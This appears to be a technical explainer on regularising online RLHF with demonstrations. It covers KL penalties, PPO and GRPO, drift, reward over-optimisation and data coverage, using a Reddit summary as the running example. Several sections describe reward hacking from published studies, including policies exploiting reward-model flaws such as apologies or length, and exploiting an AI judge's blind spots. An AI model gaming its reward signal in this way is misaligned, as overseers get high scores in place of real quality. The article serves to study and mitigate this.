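# Using expert demonstrations to regularise online reinforcement learning from human feedback

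## Demonstrations, reward models and online training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic method in three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. The last step is online when the language model writes new responses as it learns and the reward model scores each of them.

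A reward model only approximates what people want, so a language model that trains against it for long enough can drift away from good human writing towards text that merely scores well. Some remedies bring demonstrations, which are responses that a human expert or a stronger model wrote before training began, back into the online step. They aim to keep the language model near good answers while still letting it find better ones. Such restraints are generally called regularisation.

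In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI to summarise posts from the forum site Reddit. The prompt we will follow through the pipeline is a post in which a 20-year-old man asks for tips before his first ever date, a bicycle trip to the beach. He also wrote a short summary of the post, which serves as the demonstration. The summary is imperfect, since it mentions a first date after three years in a relationship but leaves out that he has never been on a date.

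### Supervised fine-tuning

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, write the probability of a whole response as a product over its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\; \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $y_t$ is the $t$-th of its $T$ tokens, $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before $y_t$, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. The model is called a policy when it is viewed as a probability distribution over responses.

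Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the weights to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. With $D$ for the stored set of prompts and demonstrations, it maximises

$$J_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

This is ordinary maximum likelihood, which the wider reinforcement learning literature calls behaviour cloning. On the beach post, training raises the probability of the first word of the poster's summary given the post, then of the second word given the post and the first word, and so on. Every token gets the same weight, as Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*. Stiennon and colleagues objected that this treats an invented fact the same as a harmless choice of synonym, and that it rewards the model for putting probability on poor demonstrations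 as well as good ones. The model would learn to copy the beach summary, including its omission.

### The reward model

Comparing two answers is often easier than writing an ideal one, which is the argument Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give for moving from demonstrations to preferences. A labeller reads the beach post and two summaries of it, and picks the better. The reward model $r(x,y)$ then has to assign scores that explain such choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

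$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $y_w$ is the response the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the other one. Equal scores mean a 50% chance of either choice. A lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ averaged over the collected comparisons.

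To train InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that follows instructions, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*) asked labellers to rank four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Their reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who supplied the training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6%. Labellers agreed with one another at about the same rate (72.6%), so much of the error probably reflects real disagreement between people. Still, the next stage trains on the reward model's scores, which don't match a labeller's choice in more than a quarter of comparisons.

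Only differences between scores affect the formula, so adding a constant to every score does not change its result. Both OpenAI teams shifted the scores so that the demonstrations had a mean of zero. A positive score then means, roughly, that the reward model rates a response above a typical demonstration.

### Sampling, scoring and the KL penalty

Online training starts with a copy of the fine-tuned model as the policy, then repeats a loop. The policy receives the beach post and writes a summary. The reward model scores the summary, and an update makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The updated policy then writes new summaries.

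Stiennon and colleagues did not train on the raw score. Their full reward was

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The first term is the reward model's score. In the second, $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model produced by supervised fine-tuning. The logarithm is positive when the policy gives the response a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative when it gives a lower one. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference model. The logarithm's average over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is why the second term is called the KL penalty.

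A modest gain in apparent quality can offset the penalty for a large change in probability. Suppose the policy has doubled the probability of each token in a 40-token summary. The log-ratio is then $40 \times \log 2$, about 27.7, and with the $\beta$ of 0.02 that Ouyang and colleagues used, the penalty is 0.55 points. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.55 corresponds to winning about 63% of comparisons.

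Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and to keep its responses close to the kind the reward model was trained on, where the scores are more trustworthy. Moving beyond those responses leads to reward over-optimisation, where the score still rises while true quality falls. The penalised objective also has an exact solution, which is a reweighted version of the reference model.

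Training against a learned reward in this way produced a policy that outperformed its demonstrations. Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. The trained policies wrote longer summaries, which explains part of the gap, but after a correction for length the 6.7-billion-parameter policy still won about 65% of comparisons with the human summaries. Any method that ties the policy to demonstrations therefore risks preventing such gains if the tie is too tight.

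### PPO and GRPO

The loop leaves open how large each update should be. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed for robot simulations and video games, limits it by clipping. Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the policy that wrote the current batch of responses. For each token PPO computes the ratio of new to old probability,

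$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

and maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the outcome was than expected at that point in the response. In PPO, this expectation comes from the value model, a separate network trained alongside the policy.

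Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a token's ratio has already reached 1.3. If its advantage is +1, the minimum is the clipped term, 1.2, which is constant, so there is no further incentive to raise the token's probability. If its advantage is −1, the minimum is the unclipped term, −1.3, whose gradient pushes the probability back down. Clipping therefore keeps an update from overdoing a change that looks good while still letting it undo one that looks bad. On seven simulated-robot tasks, where the simulator supplies the reward, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no restraint, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result.

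Clipping limits how far the policy moves in each round of training, but not how far it moves in total, because $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is replaced after every batch. InstructGPT's online stage used 256,000 responses in batches of 512, so small changes could accumulate over about 500 rounds. The KL penalty restrains this accumulated change by measuring how far the policy has moved from where it started.

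Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does away with the value model, which is typically about as large as the policy and costs a good deal of memory. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its score relative to the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

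Every token in a response receives that response's advantage. The clipped update is the same as in PPO, but the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss rather than part of the reward.

Suppose the policy writes four summaries of the beach post and the reward model gives them 1.6, 0.8, 0.4 and −0.4. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.72, so the advantages are roughly 1.39, 0.28, −0.28 and −1.39. The third summary scored above zero, the level of an average demonstration, but GRPO still makes it less probable because its score is below the group mean. GRPO compares each summary only with its group, which contains no demonstrations. If all four summaries had received the same score, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the reward on that prompt.

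DeepSeek drew 64 responses per question, set $\beta$ to 0.04 and scored the responses with a learned reward model. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% after supervised fine-tuning to 51.7% after reinforcement learning.

### Where the responses and the rewards come from

Zhao and colleagues call data on-policy if the model being trained generated it, and off-policy otherwise. They keep this separate from the older distinction between online and offline learning, which concerns whether new data keeps arriving. Demonstrations are off-policy, as are stored responses reused from an earlier stage of training. In practice, a batch generated by $\pi_{\text{old}}$ just before an update counts as on-policy, and the ratio $\rho_t$ corrects for the small mismatch with the current model.

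A demonstration can contain a step that the policy would almost never take by itself, whereas the policy's own responses show the mistakes it actually makes. These include what it does after a bad opening sentence, a situation that supervised fine-tuning on clean human text seldom covers.

A learned reward is a reward model's score, while a verifiable reward comes from what *Sparsity Curse* (2026) describes as an objective verifier, such as an answer checker, a set of rules or a suite of software tests. If one of four attempts at a mathematics problem is correct, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and GRPO assigns advantages of about 1.73 to the correct attempt and −0.58 to each of the others. An expert's solution would be most useful on a problem too hard for the policy, but there all four attempts fail and the update vanishes.

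According to Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek used rule-based rewards for the reasoning stage of its R1 model and avoided neural reward models there, to prevent the policy from exploiting a reward model's flaws. It added learned preference rewards only in the last stage, for helpfulness and safety. No rule-based checker exists for the beach summary. Experiments with verifiable rewards can show a good deal about the balance between imitation and exploration, but they are much weaker evidence about over-optimising a learned reward, because they don't use one.

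### Two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and the answer depends on which of the two supplies the samples. Write $\pi_E$ for the distribution of responses that the experts would give. The forward KL averages over the experts' responses:

$$\text{KL}(\pi_E \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_E}\left[\log \frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\right]$$

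It is large when the experts write things that the policy considers improbable. The reverse KL averages over the policy's responses:

$$\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_E) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_E(y \mid x)}\right]$$

It is large when the policy writes things that the experts would not.

Suppose experts end half their summaries with a question, and the policy ends 90% of its summaries with one. The forward KL is 0.51 and the reverse KL is 0.37. If the policy ends every summary with a question, the forward KL becomes infinite, while the reverse KL rises only to 0.69.

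*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that minimising the forward KL to the demonstrations is the same as supervised fine-tuning. The experts' probabilities do not depend on $\theta$, so the only term left to optimise is the average of $\log \pi_\theta$ over the demonstrations, which can be computed from a stored file. The reverse KL needs fresh responses from the policy and the probability that an expert would have written each one, which the demonstrations don't include. The standard pipeline instead penalises the reverse KL to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a model whose probabilities can be computed.

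### What happens to the demonstrations

For InstructGPT, labellers wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, most of which they had also written. The online stage used about 31,000 different prompts from customers, without human-written answers. Ouyang and colleagues added a supervised term to the objective at that stage to keep the model from losing older skills. The term raised the probability of general pretraining text, but did not include the demonstrations.

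So the policy trains on the poster's own summary of the beach trip before the online loop begins, but not during it. In the Reddit experiments, labellers also compared samples that included human summaries, which gave those summaries some influence on the reward model. During the loop, the demonstrations still influence the policy indirectly through a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a network that learned them imperfectly.

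Some methods remove even that link. The iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* resets the reference model to the current policy at the start of every iteration, so the penalty no longer measures distance from the fine-tuned model. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some recent work on verifiable rewards drops the penalty entirely, on the grounds that it is too conservative for long chains of reasoning. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), which uses learned rewards from language-model judges on tasks without checkable answers, also sets $\beta$ to zero, in this case because the penalty had not improved performance. With $\beta$ at zero, the demonstrations affect online training only through its starting weights, which every update can overwrite.

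## What drift is and how it leads to reward over-optimisation

Drift is the movement of a policy's responses away from a specified distribution. That distribution can be the demonstrations, the outputs of the model fine-tuned on them, or the responses that labellers compared to train the reward model. A policy can stay close to one of these while moving away from another, so referring to all three as "the data" is imprecise.

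### Three distributions

Take a single feature of the Reddit summaries, whether they are in the first person ("I've never been on a date"). Suppose that 90% of the demonstrations are, and 70% of the fine-tuned model's summaries. Suppose also that the reward model learned from an older model's summaries, of which only 10% are. Here is the reverse KL from each distribution for two possible policies:

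| Policy's share of first-person summaries | KL from demonstrations | KL from fine-tuned model | KL from reward model's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0.12 | 1.76 |
| 30% | 1.03 | 0.34 | 0.15 |

The 90% policy matches the demonstrations exactly on this feature, and its move from the fine-tuned model would add little to a KL penalty. Yet nine in ten of its summaries are of a kind that made up only a tenth of the reward model's training data. The 30% policy mostly writes the kind of summary that was common in that data, but it no longer matches the demonstrations. Pulling a policy towards demonstrations therefore keeps its scores trustworthy only if the reward model was trained on text like the demonstrations.

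*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyses the simplest version of the pipeline, in which labellers compare pairs sampled from the fine-tuned model. Because the reward model is trained on these samples, a KL penalty that limits the distance from the fine-tuned model also limits the distance from the reward model's data. However, the fine-tuned model's outputs still differ from the demonstrations. On the Reddit task, the paper's fine-tuned models beat the reference summaries in only 18% to 32% of comparisons judged by a large reward model, whereas a faithful copy of the human writers would win about half.

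### How small errors compound

Supervised fine-tuning seldom shows a model how to continue after its own mistakes. Suppose its summary of the beach post opens with "My girlfriend and I". The rest of the summary then builds on a relationship that doesn't exist, which leads to more errors.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the classic bound in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If a learner errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations an expert meets, it can make up to $T^2\varepsilon$ mistakes on average over $T$ steps, because the first mistake can come at any step and, in the worst case, every later step goes wrong too. With one error per thousand tokens, the bound is 1.6 wrong tokens in a 40-token summary and 160 in a 400-token answer. If errors did not lead to further errors, the averages would be 0.04 and 0.4.

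*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no algorithm can beat this quadratic growth without further assumptions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that, under reasonable assumptions, the number of demonstrations needed does not have to grow with length if training uses the logarithmic loss, as supervised fine-tuning does. The assumptions are that the total reward for a response stays within a fixed range, and that the class of models contains the expert and is not too complex. A single bounded score per response meets the first assumption, but it is less clear whether a network can represent the people who wrote the demonstrations. In the paper's small language-generation experiments, performance was largely independent of length, though the results were less clean than on simulated walking.

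*Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested for drift in a 4-billion-parameter student model fine-tuned on reasoning written by larger teacher models. It compared the student's next-token probabilities after its own text with those after the teacher's text, and the divergence grew with length. Any two texts that diverge will produce some of this growth, so the result shows that the student's text becomes less like the teacher's, but not necessarily that its answers get worse. The teacher's own predictions diverged in the same way when it continued the student's text. This is a problem for the KL penalty, which relies on a frozen model's probabilities for text that the policy wrote. The less that text resembles the frozen model's training data, the less those probabilities indicate what an expert would have written.

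Online training reduces the problem of compounding errors, because the policy learns from its own text, including its mistakes. But the reward model then has to score that text.

### The argument from drift to over-optimisation

The usual argument is that a reward model is accurate only near the responses it learned from, and that optimisation favours whatever the reward model overrates. As the policy moves away from those responses, its score therefore diverges from its quality. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in terms of this divergence, as occurring when the proxy reward correlates with the true reward under a base policy but the correlation breaks down under optimisation.

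Ackermann and colleagues work out when the premise about accuracy holds. If no setting of the reward model's weights matches human judgement everywhere, training finds the weights that best fit the response pairs it sees. When the policy starts writing different responses, different weights would fit better, and even unlimited comparisons of the old kind would not be enough to find them. A reward model that could represent human judgement exactly would avoid this problem, given enough data. In a toy task where each action is a point in a plane, they trained a reward model with only four hidden units. As the policy changed, the model's agreement with the true reward fell, and the true reward rose and then declined.

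Reward models also make mistakes close to their training data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes errors on unfamiliar responses from spurious correlations that a reward model learns in training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. That flaw existed before the policy had drifted at all. Keeping the policy near the data limits how far it can exploit such a flaw, but does not remove the flaw. It is therefore safer to assume only that reward models are usually more accurate near their training data than far from it.

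Optimisation can exploit flaws in the reward model without any intent on the policy's part. If an apology adds a point to the score, apologetic responses get higher advantages and each update makes them more probable. Lambert describes an experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained the policy against one reward model and used the other only as a check. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second. The experiment probably understates the problem, since two reward models trained on the same kind of data will share many flaws.

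Even if both premises hold, quality falls only if the harm from the reward model's errors outgrows the real improvement, and whether that happens is an empirical question.

### Gold and proxy reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the experiment that most later work builds on. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, 90,000 of which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy using PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score during training. They also tried best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one the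 proxy scores highest.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain, and $\beta$ sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces it (this $\beta$ is not the penalty coefficient). Under this formula, the gold score for reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the derivative is zero, and returns to its starting level at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score peaked higher and at a larger distance. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from training but peaked at almost the same KL.

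Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and equally variable. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, but each extra proxy point still raises the gold score by half a point on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to responses outside the proxy's training data, where a pattern such as "longer answers are better" stops holding. The argument depends on this explanation, which they infer from the shape of the curves.

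They then applied the KL penalty at several strengths. Every run followed the same curve of gold score against KL, and the penalty only made the run settle at an earlier point on it, much as early stopping would. At a given KL, the penalised runs had higher proxy scores but not measurably higher gold scores. Lambert's textbook, however, states that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be sensitive to training settings, and they tested it with only one policy size and one reward model size.

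If the result holds generally, a penalty on distance from the starting model limits how far the model drifts but cannot improve the quality it reaches at a given distance. Improving that quality requires better information about quality, from a larger reward model, more comparisons or, possibly, demonstrations.

The gold model is also a learned reward, so the experiment cannot show errors the gold model shares with the proxies, or ways it departs from what people want. But the hump also appears in other settings. Rafailov and colleagues found it with direct preference optimisation and two related methods, which fit the policy to preference pairs without a separate reward model. They measured quality by having GPT-4 compare the policy's summaries with human ones. With loose limits on KL, most runs peaked after a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

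### Drift that helps, and harm without much drift

The gold score peaks some way from the starting point, so a policy that never drifted would never improve. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on mathematical reasoning, makes the point for answers that an automatic check can mark. If the reference model succeeds with probability $a$ and the new policy with probability $b$, the KL between them must be at least

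$$b \log\frac{b}{a} + (1-b)\log\frac{1-b}{1-a}$$

Raising the probability of a correct answer from 25% to 50% requires a KL divergence from the reference model of at least 0.14 nats, and raising it from 1% to 50% requires at least 1.61. These minimums apply to any training method, and the harder the problem was for the reference model, the more drift a solution requires. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a trade-off in which the KL penalty keeps the reward model accurate but limits how much the policy can learn.

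A policy can also improve while moving away from good examples. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, policies assigned less probability to the responses labellers had preferred as training went on. Quality rose at first as this probability fell, and dropped only after a certain point.

The converse danger is over-optimisation that a KL measurement hardly shows. Suppose the reference model would write some piece of gibberish once in a billion responses, and the reward model mistakenly gives it 1,000 points. A policy that writes it once in a hundred responses raises its average score by about 10 points. The KL from the reference model is only 0.15, because 99% of the responses are unchanged. (The $\chi^2$ divergence, a version of which *Correlated Proxies* proposes to penalise instead, would be about 100,000.)

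Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size, some policies reach arbitrarily high reward with no more real value than the base model, despite the KL penalty. With light-tailed errors, loosening the penalty can bring arbitrarily large real gains. The errors of the reward models they examined looked light-tailed, so the heavy-tailed result is a warning about future reward signals more than a description of the ones they tested.

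A milder version already occurs. Rafailov and colleagues found that the change in a response's probability correlated more strongly with its length under tighter KL limits. They suggest that a policy that can change only slightly relies more on the simplest feature rewarded in the preference data.

### How much the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but could not fit a clean law to the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied one in September 2026. In their model, the gold rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. For a policy with KL at most $K$ from the reference model, and a preference dataset of $M$ comparisons, the gain in gold reward is at most

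$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The part with $K$ comes from the fact that, for any positive $t$, the gain cannot exceed $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$. Choosing $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$ minimises this bound, giving $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. There is therefore no gain when $K$ is zero, and doubling the maximum gain takes four times the KL. The part with $M$ arises because comparisons provide no information about responses that never appeared in them, so once $K$ passes roughly $\log(pM)$, further drift cannot add to the guaranteed ceiling. Collecting 500 times as many comparisons raises this threshold by only about 6.2 units of KL.

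To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score reached with each proxy grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 95% to 99% of the variation across ten settings. $M$ and $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse. $\log M$ fitted nearly as well for the smallest proxy and slightly better when the labels were noisy, so the evidence that growth is slow is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

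The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed reference model instead of training a policy, and the proxies were trained on responses from that same model. The results are therefore good evidence of how much optimisation a preference dataset can support, but weak evidence of what happens when online training produces kinds of text that the reference model would hardly ever write.

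### Correcting the reward model for the policy's shift

If the problem is that the reward model was fitted to responses unlike those the policy now produces, one remedy is to refit it as the policy changes, most directly with fresh human labels. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting a given distance $d$ into $k$ rounds and training a new reward model for each would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score, assuming the constants stay the same across rounds.

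Ackermann and colleagues propose a version without new labels. It reuses the original comparisons but gives more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. With $\pi_1$ for the fine-tuned model and $\pi_i$ for the current policy, the weight of a comparison is

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)}$$

This is importance weighting, a standard way to estimate an average over one distribution from samples of another. If the policy has doubled the probability of both summaries in a pair, the pair gets a weight of four. The method trains the policy for 100,000 samples, refits the reward model with these weights, and continues training. At each refit it also makes the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, since the reward model should now be accurate on that policy's summaries.

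On the Reddit task, a 1-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time after three rounds, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO, as judged by a learned gold reward model. When GPT-4.1 nano provided both the labels and the final judgements, the win rates were 70.4% and 57.0%.

The weighting itself may contribute little to the improvement. In a test with a single random seed, PPO reached 59.6%, moving the KL reference while keeping the old reward model gave 67.5%, and the full two-round method gave 68.6%. The last difference, 1.1 points, is smaller than the variation between seeds in the main experiment. The weights were also almost equal in practice. If the policy has doubled the probability of every token in two 40-token summaries, the raw weight is $2^{80}$, which would outweigh every other comparison. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise the weights to the power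 0.001, which turns $2^{80}$ into about 1.06. Reweighting also cannot supply judgements on kinds of response that the original pairs lack.

Letting the policy move further from the fine-tuned model in stages raised the win rate by about eight percentage points. Weakening the original penalty also helped, but less than the full method.

### Measuring drift

Drift is usually measured as the KL from the reference model, which can be computed from probabilities that training already produces. KL measures how much the model has changed, but not in what way. Gao and colleagues note that some changes raise the KL without affecting either reward, while small, targeted changes can alter behaviour substantially. They also found that PPO moves much further from the reference model in KL than best-of-$n$ does for a similar improvement, so the same KL can reflect different amounts of optimisation under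 different methods. The reference is usually the fine-tuned model, so the KL may be a poor guide to the distance from the demonstrations.

The probability that the policy assigns to held-out demonstrations measures that distance more directly. It falls when the policy stops covering what experts write, but it may not reveal new behaviours. A policy could assign the demonstrations nearly the same probability as before even if a tenth of its responses were ones no expert would write.

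Entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are, and a sharp fall is a sign that the policy is settling on a few ways of answering. Entropy doesn't show which ways those are. A policy that writes 90% of its summaries in the first person has the same entropy on that choice (0.33 nats) as one that writes 10% of them that way. Diversity measures compare several complete responses to a prompt, for example by counting distinct phrases. They detect repetition across responses, but can still give a high score when every response is an apology, if each is worded differently.

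Judged naturalness, where people or a language model rate whether a response reads like good human writing, comes closest to what most people mean by drift. Human judges are expensive, and a summary can be fluent but false. Using a language model as the judge brings back the problem of over-optimisation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a policy trained on an AI judge's scores can learn to exploit that judge's blind spots. The judge that measures drift should therefore not also supply the reward.

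Because each measure misses something, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends tracking several during training, including KL, the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons and the responses with the most extreme scores. Simple counts, such as answer length, also help. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model was trained on a proxy reward, and its answers grew by 87 words on average, until many reached the length limit. Over the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. A plot of answer length would have revealed the problem, but only because the policy was raising its proxy reward by writing longer answers.

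## Which responses the offline data covers

Coverage measures how well a fixed dataset represents the responses a policy would produce. It determines how far a reward model's accuracy on stored comparisons carries over to the text the policy writes.

### The density ratio

Write $\mu(y \mid x)$ for the distribution that produced the stored responses. The density-ratio coefficient of a policy $\pi$ is

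$$C(\pi) = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

It equals 1 only when the policy and the data have the same distribution, and it is infinite if the policy can generate a response that the data could never contain.

Suppose that one summary of the beach post has probability 0.001 in the data and 0.5 under the policy, a ratio of 500, and that the reward model's root-mean-square error on the data is 0.05 points, which is a mean squared error of 0.0025. In the worst case, all of that error falls on this summary, so its squared error is 0.0025/0.001 = 2.5, an error of about 1.6 points. The mean squared error under the policy is then 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25, and the root-mean-square error is about 1.1 points. In general, the root-mean-square error can grow by a factor of up to $\sqrt{C}$, here about 22.

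Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward error of 0.05 points shifts a 50% preference probability to 51%, and an error of 1.1 points shifts it to 75%. A reward model could therefore look nearly perfect on held-out comparisons and still badly misjudge half of what the policy writes. In the worst case, the error falls on the one summary that the policy favours. This is more likely than it would be if the policy had drifted at random, because training favours whatever the reward model overrates.

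### Covering every policy or one good policy

The paper *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) gives the two standard versions of the coverage condition. Single-policy coverage applies the ratio only to the optimal policy. All-policy coverage uses the largest ratio among all the policies that training could return.

All-policy coverage is a very strong requirement for text. If the class includes a policy that always gives the same response, the coefficient is at least 1 divided by that response's probability in the data. If each token in a 40-token summary has probability one half, the summary has a probability of about $10^{-12}$, so the coefficient is at least a trillion. Single-policy coverage requires only that the data include what a good policy would write. According to *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement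 Learning?* (2026), the theory of offline learning has gradually moved from the all-policy condition to the single-policy one.

That paper also cites work that needs the data to cover only individual steps, which is much easier than covering whole sequences. A robot can reach the same position by many routes, so data about one route helps with others. This helps less with text, because the usual formulation treats all the tokens so far as the current position. If a policy makes each of 40 tokens 1.2 times as probable, the whole sequence becomes about 1,470 times as probable.

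Good demonstrations help with single-policy coverage, since experts write the kind of response that a good policy should produce. But the demonstrations include no judgements, so they don't show how much worse other responses are.

### Coverage in terms of reward-model error

The density ratio treats every response as unrelated to every other. A reward model generalises between them, which allows a weaker coefficient:

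$$C_{\mathcal{R}}(\pi) = \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[(r(x,y) - r^*(x,y))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[(r(x,y) - r^*(x,y))^2\big]}$$

Here $r^*$ is the true reward and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward models that training could return. *A Natural Extension To Online Algorithms For Hybrid RL With Limited Coverage* (Tan and Xu, 2024) defines the coefficient for tasks with many steps, and this is its form when a response receives a single score. The coefficient never exceeds the density ratio and can be far smaller.

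For preference data, where only differences between scores matter, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares how much the responses' features vary under the policy and in the data. Suppose a reward model can be wrong only about how many points each extra word is worth. If the standard deviation of summary length is 10 words in the data and 20 under the policy, the ratio of variances is 4, and the typical error on a pair of summaries is twice as large under the policy as in the data. This holds even if none of the policy's summaries appear in the data.

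Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use a similar idea to explain how preference training can favour responses that nobody compared. For example, a model might start with three equally probable summaries, where A is all opinion, B is half opinion and half fact, and C is all fact. Labellers compare only A and B, and prefer B. If the model's log-probabilities depend on one weight for opinion and one for fact, training lowers the first and raises the second. If each weight shifts by one unit, A ends up at 9%, B at 24% and C at 67%. B has become less probable even though labellers preferred it, an effect that Rafailov and colleagues observed in practice. Most of the probability has gone to C, which no labeller saw.

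This is an improvement if more fact is always better, but a mistake if readers want a mix. The case for the weaker coefficient depends on the same rule holding outside the data. Gao and colleagues attributed over-optimisation mostly to rules that stop holding there.

### New responses and new labels

Successful exploration can raise a good but rare response from a probability of 0.001 to 0.5, a ratio of 500 between the new and old probabilities. Promoting a bad response that the reward model overrates can produce the same ratio. Imitation keeps the ratio low by staying with responses already in the data. Online sampling reaches other responses, but judging whether they are good requires a score that is reliable for them.

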